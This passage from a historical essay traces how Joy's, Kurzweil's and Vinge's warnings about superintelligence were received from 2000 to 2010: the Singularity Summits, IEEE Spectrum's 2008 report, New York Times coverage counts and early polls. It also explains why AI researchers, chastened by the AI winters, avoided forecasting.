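This last complaint was fair, since faster computers do not by themselves explain how anyone would arrive at an intelligent robot. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl alarmed people who could still change policy, while Joy was worried about accidents that would leave nobody able to do so. Brown and Duguid also argued that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they foretold by warning of them. By that reasoning, society restrains a technology partly because someone like Joy is heard, and Brown and Duguid did end by thanking him. In a longer reply the next year, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) still held that recognising the problems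 was vital, but they wanted to keep possible threats from "looming out of proportion".

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to Bill Joy's remedy. In passages that the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reprints from *Technology Review*, he wrote that people cannot even decide whether cars have been good for society on balance, so he did not see how they could judge an invention before it exists. He added that faster chips do not make machines smarter, let alone able to reproduce.

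Joy got no more support from people who had been discussing these dangers for years. More (2000) scolded him in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* for a "public show of ignorance" of earlier thinking and called relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil (2000) argued in *Promise and Peril* that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Yudkowsky was still trying to hasten the singularity that year. The best-known public warning about intelligent machines came when the people who took such machines most seriously were mostly looking forward to them.

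In October 2000 Joy was still giving at least one talk a week, including a public lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Nobody recorded why the debate faded, but the replies suggest the reason may have been that Joy tied his warning to a single proposal, relinquishment, which hardly anyone who answered him in print would accept. Kurzweil agreed with much of what Joy wrote about the dangers, but because he rejected relinquishment, the two men appeared simply as opponents. Joy had not proposed a smaller step that a reader, a company or an official could take.

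The other two technologies were also more relevant to debates about the present. In April 2003 the science committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology while it was considering a funding bill, and Kurzweil testified. Kurzweil (2003), *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, presents Joy's essay as a proposal to give up nanotechnology. Kurzweil told the committee that doing so would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. He named engineered diseases as the most immediate danger and gave AI only a few sentences.

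Kurzweil also answered Joy's general fear by comparing it to the fear of computer viruses, which also copy themselves. People had once expected viruses to destroy computer networks, but defensive software had kept them to a nuisance. Kurzweil thought Joy's picture was frightening because it placed future dangers in today's unprepared world, whereas defences would improve along with the threats. That may be right for computer viruses and germs, where the defenders are as clever as the attackers. But the analogy is no reason to feel safe from a machine cleverer than its defenders, which the committee was not considering.

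### Kurzweil's books

Kurzweil ended *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) with a forecast of machines that nobody could tell apart from people, and developed it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His main claim, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that technology improves by a constant factor in each period. He says most people expect it to improve by a constant amount, so they are always surprised. In his testimony he estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about as much progress as twenty thousand years at the rate at the time.

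His favourite example was the human genome. He told the House committee that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and that many of them scoffed at a plan to finish in fifteen years. At a steady rate the job would have taken ten thousand years. If the yearly output doubles every year, however, just over 1 per cent of the work is done after seven years and all of it is done during the fourteenth, so progress in the early years would have given the sceptics almost no indication of when the job would end.

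The genome is a convenient example because its length was known, but nobody knows how much work machine intelligence will take, or whether faster computers are what it needs. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the singularity at about 2045. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) gives his forecast as "around 2030", after the computing power available to humanity had grown by a factor of 10<sup>14</sup>. That date does not fit well with that factor. Growth of 10<sup>14</sup> takes between 46 and 47 doublings, which at one a year from 2005 would last until about 2051. Kurzweil believed that the doubling was getting faster, which would bring the date forward to the 2040s. To reach 10<sup>14</sup> by 2030, computing power would have to double every six or seven months.

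His singularity was also a different event from Good's. Kurzweil (2001), *The Singularity*, described it for a general audience as "a merger between human intelligence and machine intelligence". If people and machines merge, hardly anyone is left whose control the machines could escape, so Good's condition that the machine be docile loses most of its importance. Kurzweil discussed dangers, as his answers to Joy show, but he also promised that medicine and tiny robots in the bloodstream would keep people healthy indefinitely, and that people would later copy their minds into computers. Readers of about his age (he was 57 when the book came out) had an obvious personal interest in whether the dates were right.

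It is hard to establish how many people read *The Singularity Is Near*. In April 2006 the press release for the first Singularity Summit, Singularity Institute's *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), called it best-selling, but publicists use that term freely and it gives no number. There is better evidence of the book's influence on educated readers. Donoho, a Stanford statistician who thinks the idea is mistaken, writes that Kurzweil's audacity "firmly planted" it in the minds of intellectuals, and that Yudkowsky and the readers of LessWrong then drew attention to the danger. Donoho has no reason to flatter Kurzweil or Yudkowsky, but he was writing eighteen years later and offers only his own recollection as evidence.

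In "The Singularity Is Far", his response to Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson allowed that people might have superintelligent AI, uploaded minds and eternal life within a century. He thought these things less likely than many of his fellow "nerds" supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty, disease or climate change. Douglas Hofstadter, who had won a Pulitzer Prize for a book on minds and machines, took Kurzweil's earlier book seriously enough to write a paper about it, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity". Both men mainly disputed how likely Kurzweil's future was or how soon it might come, and a critic who won that argument did not need to ask whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

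### The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2009

The Singularity Institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit in 2006. The first was a free event on 13 May at Stanford University, co-hosted by the university's Symbolic Systems Program. *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006) lists about 1,800 seats and thirteen speakers, including Kurzweil, Thiel, Hofstadter, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, More and the novelist Cory Doctorow. The institute's press release gave journalists two descriptions of the singularity. It defined the
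singularity as the creation of superintelligence in the coming decades, then quoted Kurzweil, who called it a period of change so rapid that human life would be "irreversibly transformed".

The organisers did invite critics. According to *short attention span theater* (2006), a blog post by an audience member, Hofstadter spoke second and used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction that people would upload their minds. Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, showed films of Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a desert race in 2005. A blogger who attended wrote in *Is the singularity near?* (2006) that Thrun's talk was one of the three most valuable of the day, but that he had little to say about the singularity. Thrun's presence lent the event some standing in AI research.

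The second Summit was held over two days in San Francisco in September 2007. The keynote speaker was Rodney Brooks, a professor of robotics at MIT and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reports that he talked mostly about his own robots and how they might contribute to the technologies a singularity would need. Brooks also asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed anything unexpected emerging in its network of computers, then probably the largest in the world, and Norvig said it had not. An attendee's report, IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, saw the event as a sign that the idea of machines with ideas of their own was "creeping further and further into general consciousness". The Summit stayed in the San Francisco area in 2008 and moved to New York in 2009. It regularly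 drew more than 800 people, according to the institute's own page on the Summit.

*Forbes* covered the fourth Summit, held in early October 2009 at the 92nd Street Y in Manhattan. A weekend ticket cost $498, and Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, counted more than 800 attendees. Her report introduces the speakers as "well-known tech soothsayers" and names Kurzweil first, followed by Stephen Wolfram, who had just launched the search engine Wolfram Alpha, and Aubrey de Grey, who worked on the science of ageing. It describes David Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, as the Australian who advised the makers of the *Matrix* films. Myers defines the singularity as the time when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" the human kind, which combines Kurzweil's idea of a merger with Good's idea of a machine that surpasses humans.

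The New Atlantis (2009), a journal critical of transhumanism, sent a blogger to the conference. His posts are hostile but detailed, though he skipped the first talks of the second day to "spare my sanity". During a panel on the future of science, the moderator, James Jorasch, asked whether scientists should stop their own work and work only on AI. The physicist Michael Nielsen answered that most of them lacked the skills to contribute. Jorasch suggested retraining them, and the audience applauded loudly. He then asked whether people should want the changes that everyone in the room expected. Gary Wolf, a journalist who wrote for *Wired*, replied that moral beliefs don't count for much, because a technology cannot be stopped once someone sees a benefit in it for themselves. The panel then discussed phone apps and competition between laboratories.

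A government might have asked Jorasch's second question, but Wolf's answer left no role for governments, and nobody on the panel seems to have pressed him. Later the master of ceremonies introduced Kurzweil as the reason they were all there. The New Atlantis said there was some truth in this, and that a few people tried to start a standing ovation but the rest stayed seated.

### IEEE Spectrum's special report of June 2008

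The singularity report in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large professional association of electrical engineers, grew out of editor Glenn Zorpette's irritation with press coverage of the subject. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, he complained of a "drumbeat of respectful and essentially credulous articles in the science press". He wrote that editors would be embarrassed to print stories about flying saucers, but that the singularity had impressive supporters, even if their achievements were usually in other fields. A film of Kurzweil's book was due that summer, and its producers were calling it "a true story about the future". Zorpette thought this had "all gone on too long".

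Zorpette directed most of his scorn at the promise of eternal life. He asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's forecast, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." That is not an argument, but he also gave a better answer, which was that believers tend to predict the singularity within about 25 years, conveniently soon enough to save them. He regretted the "too much fixation on death avoidance" in the debate, but he opened his own article with humanity's yearning to transcend death and closed it with a joke about meeting his uploaded self.

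Zorpette looked for contributors who had not already taken sides, and thought he had found them, with a few exceptions. The choice of topics mattered more than the choice of contributors. He believed that every version of the singularity had at its centre "the paradoxical yet weirdly compelling idea of a conscious machine", so he gave a large share of the issue to consciousness. The science writer John Horgan reported that neuroscientists do not know how a brain produces a mind. Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who study consciousness, argued that someone will eventually build a conscious machine. In their theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts work as a single whole with very many possible states. A camera chip with a million light sensors can record a huge number of pictures, but its sensors do not affect one another, so according to the theory the chip experiences nothing.

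Good's argument does not depend on machine consciousness, because a machine that designs a better one produces the same result whether or not it feels anything. Readers could learn a lot about the brain from the articles on consciousness without encountering the question of what happens after someone builds such a machine.

Horgan's article included a calculation relevant to when such machines might arrive. A brain may have a quadrillion connections between its cells, each passing on about ten signals a second. That makes ten quadrillion operations a second, which supercomputers were on course to exceed within a decade. The British neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that the figure might be many orders of magnitude higher, because much of the brain's work may go on inside the cells or through hormones. This is a serious objection to the estimate, but it affects the forecast less, because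 if computing power doubles every year, a brain a thousand times as powerful as expected delays the machines by ten years. A much bigger problem was that there was no known program to run on the hardware.

Brooks wrote the article that dealt most directly with machine intelligence, and he believed that human-level machines would come. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) expected many generations of slightly better systems rather than a sudden "big bang". He named four abilities that any AGI would need: to recognise objects as well as a child of two, use language like a child of four, handle things like a child of six and understand other people like a child of eight. He thought that getting there might take ten years or a hundred, and doubted that it would happen before 2030. In the abridged text in Zorpette and Horgan (2008), *The Singularity*, he also says that he was not afraid,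 because he expected people to put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and so always stay a step ahead of their machines.

Another article in the issue gives grounds to doubt this. People sending signals straight from the brain to a computer managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) mocked those who extended this trend until brain signals outran speech. He pointed out that the user has to concentrate so hard to send each bit that talking is far easier. If he was right, people would have trouble keeping up with their machines in the way Brooks expected.

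Nordmann mainly argued that technological progress had not sped up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the computer. He added that computers had improved so regularly partly because chip makers had adopted the trend as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. He worried that talk of the singularity distracted the public from problems that technology was already causing. Some readers were unpersuaded. One, commenting in 2009 as TomC, wrote that a history of acceleration would support the singularity but was not necessary to it. In TomC's view, the important question was whether anyone could build an AI that improves itself, and Nordmann had hardly discussed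 it.

The issue ended with Vinge, who stood by 2030, the later date in his 1993 forecast, provided that no catastrophe came first. Gizmodo highlighted his most dramatic scenario, in which researchers finally get an experiment right and the world changes within hours. Vinge based the scenario partly on how fast malicious software had spread across the internet, and partly on the rise of humans, who changed the world far faster than other animals could. The magazine had also asked well-known people in technology and science for their opinions. Of the ten in Zorpette and Horgan's text, three broadly accepted the idea, five rejected it or put it centuries away, and two talked about something else.

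| Position | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Broadly accepted it | John Casti (simulation researcher), Gordon Bell (computer designer), Jim Fruchterman (social entrepreneur) |
| Rejected it or thought it very distant | Gordon Moore (co-founder of Intel), Steven Pinker (psychologist), T. J. Rodgers (chip maker), Jeff Hawkins (founder of Palm), Douglas Hofstadter |
| Thought something else mattered more | Eric Hahn (software investor), Esther Dyson (technology commentator) |

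Hawkins's answer shows how little a reader can learn from such a count. He was sure that intelligence would not undergo runaway growth because, he said, any exponential growth soon runs short of matter, energy or time. Yet he expected people to build machines more intelligent than humans, possibly quite soon. Hofstadter doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries but thought the consequences would be enormous, because humans would no longer be the highest form of life on the planet. In their printed answers, neither man discussed what anyone should do about it.

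The issue included a chart of people's views, which labelled Bostrom a true believer who expected the singularity within thirty years. Bostrom protested online that the same chart quoted him, correctly, as giving less than a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2033. It also credited him with a "central argument" that he did not hold. He thought a substantial probability deserved attention even if superintelligence was more likely not to arrive by then, a view that did not fit a chart of believers and sceptics. The report drew 483 comments on the technology site Slashdot. The reader who submitted it, jbcarr83 (2008), wrote in *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity* of having the impression that most of the articles' writers expected the singularity to happen, an impression Zorpette is very unlikely to have intended.

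### Single stories without a sequel

Six pieces that are still easy to find online give some idea of what a casual reader learned. They are too few, and survived too much by chance, to support percentages. Four are Myers's report in *Forbes*, the New Atlantis posts, Zorpette's editorial and the Gizmodo item on Vinge. The fifth, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), forecasts that by 2050 robots with computers running 100 trillion instructions a second will start to rival human intelligence. The sixth is *QuickStudy*, an undated explainer in the German computer weekly Computerwoche.

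Zorpette leads with immortality, and Kurzweil is the central figure in both reports from New York. Zorpette also clearly explains the intelligence explosion, with new generations of machines arriving "in weeks or days rather than decades or years". In the Computerwoche version, people merged with machines do the inventing. The Computerwoche piece quotes Vinge's sentence about the end of the human era but adds that he did not specify whether this would be good or bad, although his paper had listed human extinction among the possible results. It then turns to Kurzweil's "unclouded" vision and its promise of immortality. Zorpette's editorial is more than a thousand words long but raises no policy question for any government. The closest the New Atlantis posts come to one is Jorasch's question about whether people should want these changes.

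Even enthusiasts could repeat the idea without its warning. In August 2008 David Wood, an executive at a smartphone software company, opened his blog post *Anticipating the singularity* with Good's famous passage and wrote that a chill had gone down his spine when he first read it (Wood, 2008). His quotation ends just before Good's condition that the machine be docile.

None of the six pieces covers government action, which helps explain why the coverage came in single episodes. Newspapers usually return to a subject when there is a new event or a decision to be made. By 2003 Congress had a nanotechnology bill and a committee that called witnesses, so Joy's fears about nanotechnology came up again three years after his essay. Superintelligence had no such bill, and no public body was responsible for the subject, so a reporter who wanted a comment had to call an inventor, a novelist or a sceptical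 professor. When the main association of AI researchers did convene a panel on the long-term future, the *New York Times* ran a story about it in July 2009.

A shortage of events cannot fully explain the limited coverage, because the Summits took place every year. But they gave reporters speakers to describe and a ticket price to quote, and little to check or follow up afterwards. Joy had written about 2030 and Kurzweil about 2045, so a journalist who returned to either prediction a year later would have had nothing new to report.

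## Measuring the coverage in the New York Times

The July 2009 *New York Times* story reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control" over computer systems. That idea seldom appeared in the newspaper. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) measured how often it did, using every article the newspaper published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than three million in total. Ethan Fast was a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Eric Horvitz was a Microsoft researcher who had co-chaired the panel in the 2009 story.

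### How the count worked

Fast and Horvitz split the articles into paragraphs, because a single sentence often makes no sense out of context and a person skimming a whole article may miss the relevant passage. A program kept only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, read each paragraph. At 15 cents a task, the total cost of $3,825 implies 25,500 readings, or 8,500 paragraphs.

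Each reader rated on five-point scales how closely the paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The reader also ticked boxes for particular hopes and concerns. One box was for people losing control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. Another was for a singularity that harms humanity, for instance because machines replace or kill people, and a third was for a singularity that brings benefits such as immortality. Fast and Horvitz give a total only for loss of control, and that total leaves out paragraphs for which readers ticked a singularity box but not the loss-of-control box.

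They then had to decide how many of the three readers needed to tick a box for it to count. They tested this on the box for military uses of AI, checking every paragraph for which at least one reader had ticked it. They agreed with the label in 81 per cent of cases. Requiring two ticks removed all the mistakes but lost 41 per cent of the genuine paragraphs, and requiring three lost 82 per cent. Many of the hopes and concerns were rare, so they accepted a single tick. They did not check the paragraphs that nobody had ticked, so they could not tell how many genuine ones all three readers had missed.

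### Loss of control: 231 mentions in thirty years

Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, or about 8 a year, when they counted every paragraph that at least one annotator had marked. The newspaper published some 100,000 articles a year, so even if each mention came from a different article, only about one article in 13,000 mentioned the subject.

Some of the 231 are probably mistakes. If readers were as accurate about loss of control as they were about military uses, about 187 are genuine. At least two readers would then have recognised about 110 of those 187, and all three would have recognised only about 34.

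That assumption may well be wrong. A soldier or a missile is easy to spot, but a reader has to decide whether a factory robot that injures a worker, or a review of a film about rebellious machines, counts as people losing control of AI. Mistakes also distort the count more when a label is rare. If a reader ticked a box by accident once in every 500 readings, 25,500 readings would produce about 51 false labels, which is 22 per cent of a total of 231 but only 5 per cent of a total of 1,000.

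Fast and Horvitz ran one test on loss of control itself. They used the labelled paragraphs to train a program to recognise the concern, then ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit. In a sample of 100 posts, about 80 per cent of its flags were correct. This offers only weak support for the figure of 187, because they had set the program to flag only cases it rated as very likely, and because Reddit posts differ from newspaper paragraphs.

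The average of 8 a year is also too high for the period before 2010, because the mentions were not evenly spread. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast's summary of the study for general readers on HackerNoon, reports that the share of articles discussing AI was more than four times as high in 2016 as in 2009. Among articles about AI, the share that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. If, for example, half of the 231 mentions came after 2009, the newspaper printed about five a year in the 24 years through 2009.

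### What readers learned about AI instead

Coverage of AI as a whole fell after 1987, when an AI winter began, and reached its lowest point in 1995. Complaints that AI was making too little progress were most common in 1988. Vinge published his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years while the newspaper's coverage of AI was declining.

Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones throughout the thirty years. They called an article optimistic if its average rating was above the middle of the scale, and readers agreed on the difference between optimism and pessimism 70 per cent of the time. The ratings don't measure what the newspaper's writers thought of superintelligence, because they covered AI in general and gave an article about a helpful search engine the same weight as one about the future of humanity.

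The newspaper's own subject keywords give a better idea of what the articles were about. Fast and Horvitz calculated which ones were most closely associated with AI in each period, and printed a selection:

| Period | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | space weapons, speech, UFO |
| 1990–1994 | science fiction, volcanoes, translation |
| 1995–1999 | chess, Mars, computer games |
| 2000–2004 | drones, vacuum cleaners, nanotechnology, longevity |
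| 2005–2009 | search engines, voice recognition systems, GPS |
| 2010–2015 | driverless vehicles, start-ups, doomsday |

"Nanotechnology" and "longevity" fit the public debates about Joy and Kurzweil, though a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify. "Doomsday" appears only in the selection for 2010–2015. Science fiction was linked to AI in every period, most strongly in the early 1990s.

For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts of the articles. Just 40 abstracts mention AI, and the earliest dates from 1977, seven years after Good published the last of his four main works on the subject. Another 247 mention robots, but in the 1950s these were mostly missiles, one of which the newspaper called "the almost human robot of the skies", and in the 1960s and 1970s mostly spacecraft. The first article to raise the concern that AI would take people's jobs appeared in the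 early 1980s, as did the first report of a robot killing a factory worker. An abstract leaves out most of an article, and a reporter in 1960 might have written "electronic brain" for what later writers called AI, so more than 40 articles certainly touched on the subject.

### What the count missed

The keyword filter had a similar weakness. It would have excluded any text that contained none of its three search terms, such as an article that used only the word "singularity", or the sentences in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine and predicted an intelligence explosion. The newspaper often prints "A.I." with full stops, and Fast and Horvitz do not mention whether their filter allowed for that. Because the program selected single paragraphs, it could also keep an article's opening on AI and drop a later paragraph about the danger.

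A *New York Times* article of October 2005 also reported that some computer scientists and software engineers had stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers", so their work could appear in the newspaper without it. But most articles about superintelligent machines would probably have used one of the search terms. Even if the filter missed as many mentions of loss of control as it caught, the newspaper would have printed only about 15 a year.

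AI coverage began to rise in late 2009, and Horvitz and Fast call the cause "unclear". They add that the rise came after a revival of neural networks (programs that learn from examples) and after the front-page story about the panel, but they did not test whether either had an effect. Horvitz's role on the panel matters most here, because he was not a neutral judge of the panel's importance.

In the HackerNoon summary, Fast wrote that experts were becoming more sceptical of radical progress in the near future while the public worried about it more, and that this could lead to badly considered regulation. He and Horvitz had paid readers do the labelling, which limited the influence of their own views. They did choose the labels and the one-tick rule, but that rule makes fear of losing control look more common than a stricter rule would.

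### Other counts of newspaper articles

Korneeva and Salge (2022), in *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, counted *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2020 by a stricter standard. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and six related terms, such as "machine learning" and "neural network", but not "robot". They found 6,811 articles and dropped the 4,185 with fewer than two matches, because a sample of 100 of these had shown that they were not really about AI. One was about a lottery winner who was interested in it. They removed a few more articles for technical reasons, which left 2,543.

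| Years | Articles about AI | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 162 | 16 |
| 1990–1999 | 106 | 11 |
| 2000–2009 | 144 | 14 |
| 2010–2014 | 141 | 28 |
| 2015–2020 | 1,990 | 332 |

Before 2010, the New York Times published little more than one article a month that was really about any aspect of AI, and only a few of these can have been about superintelligence. The search also included technical terms that researchers used when they avoided the term "artificial intelligence", so the researchers' choice of words cannot fully explain the low numbers.

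Korneeva and Salge date the sharp increase to 2015, when the number of articles rose from 33 to 95 in one year, while Fast and Horvitz found a dramatic rise from late 2009. The two results are compatible. Fast and Horvitz counted any article with at least one paragraph about AI, so much of the early growth may have been articles on other subjects that mentioned AI briefly. Korneeva and Salge's numbers also rose after 2009, to about twice the earlier average, but stayed small until 2015.

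Their totals for the 1980s and the 2000s are close. If AI had about the same share of the newspaper in both decades, that share then grew more than fourfold by 2016. By then, loss of control was also more than three times as common among AI articles as in the 1980s. By this rough calculation, the share of the newspaper mentioning loss of control of AI had grown at least twelvefold since the 1980s. Much of that growth came from increased coverage of AI, and the rest came from AI articles mentioning loss of control more often.

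Korneeva and Salge also read the articles and found that writers in the 1990s kept returning to the question of whether computers were, or would become, smarter than people. The usual answer was no, judging by headlines such as "No HAL Yet: Artificial Intelligence Visions Underestimated the Mind" and "Deep Blue Can't Triumph in the Game of Life", the latter published in 1997 as IBM's chess computer was beating the world champion. In July of that year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the newspaper that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, a board game that depends heavily on recognising patterns. Google's AlphaGo did it in 2016. So readers encountered the idea of machines that outdo people, but usually with a reassuring list of things machines could not do.

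Coverage in the *Washington Post* was apparently similar to that in the *New York Times*. For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) collected 10,089 articles about AI and automation published in the two newspapers between 1985 and 2020, and read every tenth one. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones, and coverage of work, art and education rose strongly from 2013. Two of their categories cover something close to loss of control. They used "Kasparov syndrome", after the defeated chess champion, for articles in which machines may come to outclass and overrule people, and "Frankenstein monster" for those in which machines have already taken over. But an article about a machine taking someone's job could fall into either category, so the totals do not show how often the newspapers wrote about superintelligence.

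Evidence from other newspapers is thinner. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of articles about AI in medicine, found a surge from 2015 in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Telegraph*. Coverage in the two British papers was patchy until the late 1990s. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Garvey and Maskal examined reporting on AI from 1956 to 2018 by several news organisations, including Reuters and the Associated Press, and found most of it positive. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) compared five newspapers, but only from January 2009, partly because Fast and Horvitz had found so little coverage before then.

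### Opinion polls

No known opinion poll from before 2010 asked the public about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of 45 surveys, has no dated entry from before 2017. Fast and Horvitz, writing shortly before 2017, described polls about AI as recent and cited two, from 2015 and 2016. A forgotten survey may have included an earlier question about superintelligence, but nobody asked one regularly enough to show a trend.

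Pollsters had been asking about computers since the 1960s. The survey questions described here all concerned existing computers. In 1975 the American computer magazine Creative Computing surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany, not chosen at random. Its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports that nearly half thought computer predictions influenced elections, more than a third thought computers dehumanised society to some extent, and about a quarter thought they took more jobs than they created. A national poll by Louis Harris, which The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported in January 1980, found that 60 per cent of Americans believed computers had improved life, while slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy.

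The first survey known to come close to the subject was *Artificial Intelligence Through the Eyes of the Public*, a student project from about 2011. Dodd, Grant and Seruwagi, who ran it, asked whether AI would at some point exceed all the reasoning abilities of the human brain. In 2017 the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 Americans whether AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and 50 per cent agreed and 31 per cent disagreed. The wording encouraged agreement, and several famous people had already made the claim in public, so the poll is weak evidence of what people would have said in 1995 or 2005. Without earlier polls, nobody can tell whether the public then was unworried or had never considered the matter.

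## Why AI researchers kept their distance

Reporters who wanted to know whether machines might surpass people usually asked an AI researcher, and any interested official would probably have done the same. By the 1990s, most AI researchers avoided talking about human-level machines, let alone superhuman ones. Researchers had promised human-level machines in the field's early years, and the field had twice lost funding and standing when those machines failed to appear.

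### Failed forecasts and two AI winters

Self-improving machines were among the field's first aims. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They planned to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans, and improve themselves", according to an excerpt from the proposal in The Dartmouth's *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs* (2006). They thought the right group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one summer.

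Researchers then made bolder forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1985, when Simon's twenty years were up, no machine could do the work of an office cleaner or a manager.

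Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he accepted that computers were useful for automating particular tasks and for modelling the brain. He was much harsher about the work on robots and general problem-solving that was supposed to connect the two, and he wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised".

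One of his main technical objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches for a solution has several options at each step, and every combination of options is a separate path to check. With ten options a step, a three-step puzzle has only 1,000 paths, but a twenty-step problem has 10<sup>20</sup>, and a machine that checked a billion paths a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. A program's success on a small puzzle was therefore poor evidence that it would work on a real problem.

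On BBC television, Lighthill argued with McCarthy, the psychologist Richard Gregory, and Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. The council cut its support anyway, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) calls this the turning point for the field, partly because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had just published *What Computers Can't Do*. In the United States, the military agency that paid for much of the research also began to demand practical results.

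Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, for instance to diagnose an illness. Companies bought special computers to run them, but the programs were expensive to update and failed badly on cases their rules did not cover. Cheaper ordinary computers could soon run them just as well. The market for the special machines collapsed in 1987, and American military funding for AI fell soon afterwards. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme begun in 1982 to build computers that could reason, ended ten years later without reaching its most ambitious goals.

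Researchers lost their grants in both AI winters because they had promised machines they did not deliver; fear of machines played almost no part. A forecast of superintelligence sounds like a bigger version of the same promise, even when the forecaster means it as a warning.

### The habit of promising little

In 2017, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on AI and game theory, attended a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. He remembers thinking "Whoa, at least buy me a drink first!" when a young woman sat down next to him and immediately asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen.

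Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses the field's history to explain why academics were averse to such questions. The AI winters had given researchers a bad reputation for futuristic promises, so they became much more cautious, "emphasizing rigorous results today over predictions of tomorrow". He writes that they also learned caution from their daily work, because before the rise of deep learning, a method usually worked less well than its inventors had hoped on large problems or in the messy real world. Conitzer is recalling an event from nine years earlier, but he counts himself among the academics he describes and has no obvious reason to make them look timid.

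Caution also led some researchers to avoid the term "artificial intelligence" and describe their work as machine learning, knowledge-based systems or informatics. When Müller and Bostrom wrote a questionnaire for experts in 2012, they left out "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because each term would have associated the survey with a particular group or opinion. They also avoided "human-level intelligence" because they expected it to meet resistance. They asked instead about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical human, though one expert wrote back that the meaning of "typical human" was unclear.

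Researchers had also divided the field into specialities. Someone could have a distinguished career in speech recognition or route planning without ever considering how to build a general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom write that general AI had become "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most of the field. So a reporter who asked a leading researcher about superintelligence was often asking about something outside that person's work, though few readers would have realised it.

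Reporters also remembered the old promises. In 2006 Dartmouth held a fiftieth-anniversary conference, AI@50. In *It's a no-brainer*, an article for the *Independent*, Bradbury (2006) asked why the robot butlers had not arrived and reported that developers "still have far to go". James Moor, the philosopher who organised the conference, told the college newspaper that researchers had done some of the hard things early but found some of the easy ones "almost impossible to accomplish". Programs could prove theorems decades before robots could reliably tell a cup from a bowl. This gave researchers reason to distrust anyone who extrapolated from a machine's success at something people find difficult.

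### What researchers believed before 2010

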